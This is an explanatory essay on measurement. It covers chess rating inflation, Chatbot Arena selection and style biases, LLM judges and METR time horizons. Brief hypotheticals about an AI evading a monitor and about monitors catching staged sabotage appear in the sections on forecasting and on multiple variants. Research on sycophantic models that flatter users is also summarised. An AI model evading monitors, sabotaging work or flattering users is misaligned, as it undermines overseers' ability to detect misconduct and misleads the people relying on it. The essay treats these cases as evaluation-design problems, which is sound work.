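Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, doubted that the best player in normal chess would also be the best at fast odds games, where mouse speed matters. The results discussed in that thread show how much outcomes can change with conditions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match against Leela at knight odds in January 2025, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Within a day or so, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to the same bot in blitz by 8.5 to 0.5.

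### Four ratings for the same games

The queen-for-knight bot's blitz games in the March challenge gave it a performance rating of 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2614 on FIDE's scale for slow chess, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. These ratings differ by up to 454 points because each organisation rates a different pool of players. The 2614 figure is based on the slow-chess ratings of the bot's blitz opponents, so it does not show that the bot would perform at that level in slow chess.

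Whittington (2026) objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz proves little, because people make blunders they would avoid with half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that a bot's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games. But strong players are hard to recruit for long games, and cheating is harder to detect in long online games.

There are more casual games, but they are harder to interpret. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests several reasons why they may overstate the bot's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing play on. Many copy the bot's fast pace, and some resign early because the games are unrated. One spike in the data came from a single user with more than a thousand games. Practice can also help the human players. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and said experience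 with the queen-odds bot had helped him win.

### Testing a forecast under new conditions

An evaluator can find the weak points in such a forecast by writing down where each number came from. AlphaZero's rating of 3500 was for games with full sets of pieces, and the value of a pawn came from games between human masters. Neither number came from a player trained for odds chess, and the forecast didn't specify a time limit.

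The next step is to change at least one condition and collect new results, preferably with the same opponents. If the Jerusalem players had also played blitz against the bot, the difference between their two sets of results would have measured the effect of the clock much more cleanly. When too few people are available, programs that imitate human play can replace them. Kaufman found little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving them to a human-like bot of the same strength.

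The evaluator should also ask how much training for the new conditions would add. Training can help even if it doesn't match those conditions exactly. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that a network trained for rook odds gained about 100 points over the previous network at several other handicaps, such as two missing knights. Further gains may be possible, for instance by training a bot on one person's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

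Suppose a developer finds that an AI gets past a monitor in only 5% of attempts when it can't write out its reasoning. If nobody has trained the AI to work that way, the 5% is like titotal's result against Stockfish. The developer could train a copy under the same restriction, measure its success rate at several points during training, and report how much training it had received. If the rate is still rising when the training budget runs out, the original 5% is a poor forecast for an AI trained for the task.

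## Finding and removing rating inflation

Rating inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in ability. It can happen when the players in a pool change, when developers rate a program only against its own earlier versions, or when they publish the best of many results. The opposite error, a rating that is too low, occurs when a system improves after its last test.

### Drift in the pool

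In chess, the winner of a game usually gains about as many rating points as the loser gives up. Newcomers add points to the pool with their first ratings, and players who leave take theirs away. Ratings inflate if newcomers start too high and lose points to everyone else, and deflate if they start too low and take points from everyone else. Either way, a rating of 2000 comes to represent a different strength from one decade to the next.

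FIDE's recent problem was rating deflation, although chess players often complain of inflation. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) compared five years of results with FIDE's predictions. Players with a 200-point lead were predicted to score 76% but scored 68%, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a lead of 131 points. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated 1000 performed at 1144 and players rated 2000 performed at 1731, so a 1,000-point difference in rating corresponded to a difference of less than 600 points in performance.

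Sonas mainly blames the way FIDE calculated first ratings. Between 2010 and 2013, newcomers with low first ratings tended to gain points and those with high ones tended to lose them, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Later, it became easier to get a rating, and the most common first ratings fell to between 1000 and 1199. Many of these newcomers were already better than their ratings. They took points from established players, who then became underrated themselves and took points from their own opponents. Every January from 2010, the rating list had 20,000 to 21,000 players rated 2200 or more, even though the number of weaker players kept growing.

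On 1 March 2024, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024), every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase. Sonas had proposed the formula

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating),

which turns 1000 into 1400 and 1500 into 1700. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and changed the calculation of first ratings. Sonas's version adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which is a prior like the one that gives a finite rating to a player with a perfect record. About 350,000 players got the increase, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025).

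When Sonas applied the changes to games from 2022 and 2023, they removed about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited* reports that the average rating has kept falling since the correction, by about a point a month. Deflation may have continued, but an average also falls when weak players join with accurate ratings. The analysis found falling ratings among the top 1% too, but that average can drop just because a growing list has more people in its top 1%. Repeating Sonas's comparison of predicted and actual scores would be a better test.

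Rating rules can also create points. FIDE caps a favourite's expected score at 92%, however large the rating gap, so a grandmaster gains 0.8 points for each win against a much weaker player. From 2022 to 2024, the cap applied only once per tournament, to stop strong players from collecting points in weak events. FIDE dropped that limit in 2024 because Sonas had found that favourites, on average, scored no more than 92% in games with such large rating gaps. But that average is a poor guide to how the very best players score, and in autumn 2025 FIDE removed the cap for anyone rated 2650 or more.

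### Rating the moves instead of the results

To find out whether a rating has kept its meaning, Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, ignored results and looked at the quality of the moves. They used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position. Let δ_i be how much worse move i is than the best move, adjusted so that differences count for less when one side is far ahead. Each move gets a weight

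y_i = e^(−(δ_i/s)^c),

and the player chooses it with probability p₀^(1/y_i), where p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. A player with a smaller s is better at telling good moves from slightly worse ones, while c describes how consistently the player avoids bad moves.

Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to games from three periods between players with nearly equal ratings. If ratings had inflated, players with the same rating would have a larger s in later years.

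| Rating | s in 1976–79 | s in 1991–94 | s in 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

The study found little or no inflation. Judging by the differences between neighbouring rows, the changes over 30 years were about 50 rating points at most, with slight inflation at 2600 and slight deflation at 2300. The study gives no error ranges, so these changes may be noise. If the ratings kept their meaning, there really are more very strong players than there used to be. In the 1970s only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700, but in the decade before the study usually 30 or more players did.

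This method needs a judge stronger than the players. At the search depth Regan and Haworth used, Rybka played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the best players in their sample. When such a player found a better move than Rybka's, the method counted it as a mistake. Today's engines are strong enough to judge any human player, but an AI better than every available judge can't be rated this way.

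### Drift on AI leaderboards

AI leaderboards can drift too, even if the analyst refits all the results at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. The questions kept changing, so the ratings of these retired models depend on old questions. Prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

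In a simulation of four models on two kinds of task, one model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The mix of tasks changed halfway through, and retiring one model before then led to a different final ranking than keeping all four.

A rating scale can also shift when its zero point does. If scores are relative to the average model, for instance, an unchanged model loses points whenever stronger ones join. In November 2026 the company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fixed this on its separate leaderboard for AI agents by anchoring scores to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

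### Gains against earlier versions

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its developers rated each new network by its results against the previous one and added up the gains. In *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a Go player asks how the program could be rated 15,000 when AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught program, had reached only about 5,000. Someone replies that AlphaGo's ratings were anchored to other programs, while Leela Zero played only itself.

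Games against a fixed opponent can show how much self-play ratings are inflated. ELF v0 was a Go program whose network never changed, and Leela Zero's developers regularly tested new versions against it. Each match gave ELF v0 a rating, calculated by adding the gap implied by the result to the Leela Zero version's rating. One forum user noticed that two of these ratings differed by 882 points and asked whether the difference in strength was real. Under the Elo formula, a gap that large implies a 99.4% win rate, but both ratings belonged to the same unchanged program. Uberdude (2018) replied in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* that the difference came from inflation in Leela Zero's self-play ratings.

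Accumulated errors are part of the problem. Suppose each new network plays 400 games against the last, and the two are nearly equal. The standard error of the estimated rating gap is about 17 points. After 100 such matches, the standard error of the total gain is ten times as large, or 174 points.

If every network counted, these errors would be as likely to lower the total as to raise it. But suppose a project adopts a new network only if it wins at least 55% of the 400 games. A network exactly as good as the old one will pass by luck about one time in 40 and add at least 35 points to the scale. Equally unlucky networks are rejected, so their errors don't offset this gain.

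A new network may also have learned to exploit its predecessor's particular mistakes. Its gain against that predecessor is then real, but it doesn't carry over to other opponents.

In a discussion among Leela Chess Zero users, Ellis and MathAndreas (2018) considered how to measure progress when each new network improves by less than the margin of error. MathAndreas estimated that self-play had inflated Leela Zero's gains by a factor of about three. This is one user's rough estimate, but inflation of that size could make a forecast badly wrong. A self-play gain of 300 points implies an expected score of 85% against a previously equal opponent. If the real gain is 100 points, the expected score is 64%.

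MathAndreas recommended comparing every network with a fixed network of known strength. This works until the program gets much stronger than the reference. If it wins 396 of 400 games, the standard error of the estimated rating gap is 87 points, five times as large as in an even match. Developers then need a stronger reference, which should play many games against the old one to put ratings against both on the same scale.

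Outside opponents can also show how much room for improvement remains. In *Leela Zero progress thread*, one user reports that a newer version of ELF beat Leela Zero 18–2 with equal thinking time. That score implies a lead of about 380 Elo points, though with only 20 games the 95% range is roughly 120 to 640. If Leela Zero had played only against itself, its rating could have kept rising without anyone learning that a much stronger program existed.

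### The best of many tries

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model only to votes cast while the models are anonymous.

Singh and colleagues found that developers could test several private variants of a model on the site and publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

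Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 40 points. The score of a single variant chosen before testing would be right on average. But the highest of the ten scores would on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 62 points, too high. If the developer publishes that score, the model will appear likely to win 59% of its games against an equally good opponent.

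| Variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain if the standard deviation is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 62 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 75 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 80 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 90 |

In practice, variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If true differences have a standard deviation of 24 points and noise has one of 32, the scores still have a standard deviation of 40, because 24² + 32² = 40². The best of ten is still expected to score 62 points above the mean. On average, 24²/40², or 36%, of that lead is real. The chosen variant is therefore about 22 points better than a typical one, and the other 40 points are inflation.

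*The Leaderboard Illusion* says in a summary that the gain in its simulation is about 100 points from ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20. According to the table, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

The researchers also tried this on the real site by submitting two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

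### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper's two figures support this objection. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical models' scores had overlapping error ranges.

Arena's estimate is plausible. With 3,000 evenly split votes per variant, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally strong variants would gain about 14 points by chance. With 1,000 votes each, the standard error is 11 points, so the best of 10 would gain about 17 points and the best of 27 about 22. Noise alone therefore accounts for much less than 100 points, but it can still move a model past several competitors.

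The error ranges overlap, and a 17-point difference between identical models is ordinary noise, as Arena said. But the criticism still holds, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from the difference.

Arena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But a model can be better on Chatbot Arena without being better elsewhere. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model had been customised for human preference, which can include a taste for length and formatting.

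Singh and colleagues tested a related effect by training the same model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

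### Arena's rules in 2026

Developers can still test several private variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and withdraw any of them. Arena shares the results only with the developer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, and a newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, both allow this. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

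Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has also labeled the score of a model tested anonymously before its release "preliminary" until the model collects enough new votes. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, required 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel. The 2026 rules cover every model tested anonymously but don't say how many votes are enough. A developer that wants a score published before the model's release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

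New votes remove the bias only if they replace the old ones. If a model was lucky in its first 1,000 votes and Arena adds 1,000 new ones, about half the inflation remains. With 3,000 new votes, a quarter remains. Arena can leave out old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't explain why.

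### What to check before using a rating

An evaluator should keep several reference players whose software, settings and computing budget never change, and include them in every new round of tests. If their ratings move by more than the error range, the scale has probably drifted. A model that is available only through a company's website makes a poor reference, because the company can change or withdraw it.

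Some opponents should come from outside the project, and the developer should not have used them for training or for choosing between versions. If a system has gained 300 points against its own earlier versions but only 100 against outsiders, forecasts of its results against other outsiders should use the 100-point gain.

The developer should also record every variant it tests, including those it abandons and those that differ only in their prompt or scaffold. Evaluators need this record to tell how much selection has raised the published score. They can estimate the largest likely inflation by multiplying the figure in the table for the number of variants tested by the standard error of one score.

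Testing the chosen variant again on new cases gives a better estimate of its performance. Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of a monitor, each of which catches 80% of sabotage attempts, and tests each version on its own set of 100 staged attempts. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the best version will probably catch about 88. Publishing that result would suggest that the monitor misses 12% of attempts, when it really misses 20%. If the developer tests the chosen version on 100 new attempts, its expected score is 80. The developer then has to report the new result even if it is disappointing, because switching to the runner-up and testing again would restart the selection.

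## Separating ability from style when people or models are the judges

Retesting a model on new cases removes luck from its score but doesn't change what the score measures. The rules of chess determine who wins, but on Chatbot Arena voters choose the winner, so a model's rating predicts how often people will vote for it. If voters like long answers with plenty of headings, a model can raise its rating by writing that way. The rating may still predict votes accurately, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know which model is more likely to be right.

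### Adding style to the regression

A style effect is the part of a judged result that comes from presentation and not from the quality of the work. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a way to estimate it in August 2024. The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls style control, adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

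Here β is a model's rating in log-odds units, each worth 174 Elo points. The four z values compare the two answers' length, headings, lists and bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give to that feature. If f is the amount of a feature in an answer, then

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

rescaled so that its standard deviation across all comparisons is 1. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before rescaling, an answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33.

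The regression estimates the model ratings β and the style coefficients γ together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in style. If models win more often than usual when their answers are longer than usual, the fit raises the coefficient for length rather than the models' ratings. Setting every style difference z to zero then gives a forecast for two answers in the same style.

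Suppose model P wins 60% of its votes against model Q. The ordinary fit puts P ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or 70 points. But P writes longer answers with more formatting, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the difference is the same every time. With invented coefficients, the style terms are:

| Feature | γ | z for P against Q | γ × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Lists | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
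| Headings | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.60 |

P's advantage from style is larger than its lead over Q. Subtracting it leaves a difference in ability of 0.405 − 0.60 = −0.195, which puts P 34 points behind Q. If both wrote in the same style, P would win only 45% of votes. The forecast for the next real vote should still be 60% for P, because P will keep writing long answers.

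In LMSYS's own fit, the coefficient for length was 0.249, so one standard deviation of extra length is worth 43 points. The coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Without length in the regression, the list coefficient rose to 0.111, because long answers also tend to contain more lists. The small coefficients therefore don't prove that voters ignore formatting.

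### How the rankings moved

LMSYS published rankings with controls for length, for formatting and for both. Models with overlapping error ranges could share a rank.

| Model, August 2024 | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May version) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
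| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place, but both dropped well below it. The top model, a version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, stayed first under every control.

Arena still uses the method. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the ranking code that Arena released in December 2025, which includes the extra terms for its style-controlled leaderboards. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases, which it had found by inserting comparisons into ordinary chats with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. However, Arena switched the default on its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there.

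### Correcting too little or too much

Style control adjusts only for the features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone, with a language model labelling each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them, so a harsh tone was part of doing the job well.

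Explaining the reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better, so controlling for length can remove real ability from the rating. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, because it only observed votes and did not vary the answers' length.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried a much fuller correction for style on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Using about 127,000 votes on 116 models, they controlled for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The correction moved 36 models by at least ten ranks, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. Yet the full set of features matched voters' choices only slightly more often than formatting alone, in 64.2% of comparisons rather than 63.5%.

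A one-standard-deviation increase in vocabulary variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points, compared with 14 points for length. Varied vocabulary could be decoration or a sign of good writing, and the regression treats both the same way. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. That seems right, since a model that ranks high on both is a safer choice than one whose position depends on the adjustment.

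### The Llama 4 version on Arena

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version lacked the experimental model's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

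Meta said it had "optimized" the experimental version "for conversationality". When LMArena tested the unmodified public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews. The experimental version's rank also fell when the style controls included emoji and tone, which suggests that presentation explains part of the difference between the two versions' ranks. It may not explain all of it, because Meta could have changed more than the style.

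The rating fairly summarized votes for the experimental model, but it did not predict how voters would rate the model that people could download. Under Arena's 2026 rules, if the public version of a model turns out to differ from the one Arena tested, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

### When the wrong answer wins

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. But it also cites earlier research that found people can prefer answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

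Experiments with sycophantic models, which flatter users or endorse what they already think, support the same conclusion. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable model, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging model more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Advice often has no checkable answer, so these results are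 stronger evidence that people prefer agreement than that they tolerate errors.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A judge can spot a short answer or bad grammar at a glance, but will notice a false claim only by knowing the subject or looking it up. Experts and crowd workers can therefore disagree about the same pair of answers even if both care about accuracy.

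In July 2026, Arena began to measure accuracy separately. AI search agents checked more than two million factual claims from its comparisons and estimated how likely each was to be true. In ordinary text conversations, answers contained about five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins on accuracy, by a larger margin if the gap is larger. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false.

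Arena then fits one set of ratings to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting accuracy),

with w = 0.25 by default. Votes and accuracy turned out to be only weakly correlated, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. The accuracy results depend on the search agents, which can make mistakes of their own. The combined rating is also hard to use as a forecast, since at w = 0.25 it predicts neither who will win the vote nor who will be more accurate. Ratings at w = 0 and w = 1 would answer those two questions separately. The factuality ranking was an optional setting at its launch, under "Corrections" in the leaderboard's filters, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

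### Models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so many evaluators have a language model choose the better answer. AlpacaEval, a popular test, compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed baseline model and ranks the models by how often they win. This ranking assumes the judge is consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) checked that assumption with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

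For each instruction, the judge compared the answers of three models, A, B and C, in pairs. A verdict counted as a tie if the judge's preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%. The three verdicts were inconsistent if they formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, or if the judge called A and B equal and B and C equal but preferred A to C.

| Judge | Models compared | Inconsistent, with ties | Inconsistent, without ties |
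|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Clearly different | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Similar | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Clearly different | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Similar | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies therefore involved near-ties, and cycles were rare. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

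The choice of baseline still affected the rankings, because the log-odds were not additive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, including of its own answers, GPT-4-Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the log-odds were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%, a difference of 33 Elo points. When each of the 20 models was used in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

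### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier. Averaging its verdicts over both orders cut inconsistencies by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging made inconsistencies slightly more common, because opposite verdicts cancelled out and left many ties.

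Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of inconsistent verdicts and that the judge's reasoning is also inconsistent. Their results for three similar models give this second cause little support. GPT-4-Turbo gave stable verdicts in both orders on 217 instructions, and its verdicts were inconsistent with one another on only one of those, compared with 67 of the other 588. Position bias may not have caused all 67, though, because answers close in quality are the most likely to have their verdict reversed by a change of order, and they are hard to rank consistently anyway.

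Asking the judge to reason before deciding raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with inconsistent verdicts from 68 to 153. A checklist of what a good answer should contain reduced the number with inconsistent verdicts only slightly, from 68 to 64.

### Replacing the baseline with a tournament

In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every pair of models, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into ratings. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the table shows how many were in the opposite order to Arena's, calculated from the correlations they report.

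| Method | No length control | Length control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin | 30 | 13 |

The tournament corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. However, the Arena ranking used for comparison was already style-controlled, so correcting the judge for length was bound to bring the judge's ranking closer to it. The improvement doesn't show that either ranking is nearer to the models' real ability.

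A full tournament requires many more comparisons as the pool grows. Xu and colleagues reduce that number with Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which places one new model at a time. The newcomer first faces a random ranked model. After each pairing, the program refits the ratings and picks the unused opponent rated closest to the newcomer, stopping after about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked. Adding a model to a pool of 100 takes seven pairings instead of 100. In tests without length control, SWIM matched Arena's ranking almost as well as the full tournament did. Most of its comparisons are between closely matched models, where the judge is least consistent, so running a few of the skipped pairings is a worthwhile check.

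### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but its ratings would measure only length. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on another model's verdicts after removing the verdicts that caused inconsistencies. Their measure of inconsistency fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Their inconsistency figures are much higher than Xu and colleagues' because they count every answer in an inconsistent group, rather than the share of sets of three that are inconsistent.

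A model judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still share their bias toward well-presented answers. Yu and colleagues cite a 65.7% rate of agreement among human annotators on AlpacaEval's questions. Qwen2.5-Max, the model whose verdicts they used for training, agreed with the human labels 68.9% of the time. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

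### Testing the judge

Swapping the order of the answers is the easiest test for position bias. If few verdicts change, averaging over both orders should remove most of the bias. If most change, as with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the evaluator needs a different judge.

The next test is to change the style of an answer while keeping its content, then have the judge compare the two versions. A judge that ignored style would choose each about half the time. If the version with headings and bold text wins 60% of the time, that formatting is worth 70 points to this judge. Unlike style control, this test doesn't confuse length with quality, provided the rewrite preserves the substance. Preserving it is harder when removing a feature than when adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), rewrites made by simply asking a model averaged 9.4 out of 10 for quality when adding a feature but 8.0 when removing one. A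 more careful method averaged 9.6 and 9.3. Language models gave these scores, so a person should still read a sample of the rewrites.

Changing the judge can reveal favouritism. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people preferred them. Some of that preference may be deserved, since a strong model often writes the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from favouritism. A model's preference for its own answer is justified when that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful when its own answer is wrong and the other is right.

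Cases with known answers can also be used to measure the effects of style and accuracy together. Suppose a developer wants a model to judge which of two monitors writes better reports on suspicious actions by an AI. The developer prepares 200 pairs of reports, in which one report correctly identifies a staged sabotage attempt and the other misses it, then polishes the formatting of one report in each pair, chosen at random. The judge picks the correct report 90% of the time when that report is polished and 60% of the time when the other one is. In log-odds, these rates are 2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum, 1.30, is the effect of being correct, and half their difference, 0.90, is the effect of polish. On the Elo scale, being correct adds 226 points and polish adds 156. If two monitors were equally accurate and only one wrote polished reports, that one would win about 71% of the comparisons.

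## Measuring ability above the evaluator's own

The test with 200 pairs of reports worked because the developer had staged the sabotage and knew which report was right. When an AI does work that no evaluator could do, there may be nobody who knows the right answer. Evaluators can still measure some things, with methods that differ mainly in how much the evaluator has to understand. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, but judging the quality of a computer program requires a good deal of programming knowledge.

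### When models catch up with the people

METR's time horizons depend on people finishing the same tasks as the models. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took METR's contractors eight hours or less. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A task that every leading model solves sets a lower limit on their ability but no upper limit, as a perfect record does for a chess player.

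METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average. A model that beats them may still be worse than the best specialists. The tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most real work.

METR can restore the comparison with longer tasks, but people then have to spend longer on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of developing the tasks. Making the tasks ten times as long would raise this to at least 32,000 hours and, at the same hourly rate, more than ten million dollars.

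The human times also become less reliable as tasks get harder. METR averages the times of successful attempts and has to estimate a time when nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving out the people who gave up makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would be a harder bias to correct. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

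Evaluators can also compare models without timing unaided people. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned each one to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The method measures the difference between two models on one task, including whatever the people contributed. It requires a result that anyone can measure, in this case the program's running time.

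### Games between stronger players

The rules of a game determine the result at any level of skill. When two chess engines far stronger than any person play each other, an evaluator who understands none of the moves can count the wins and fit an Elo rating.

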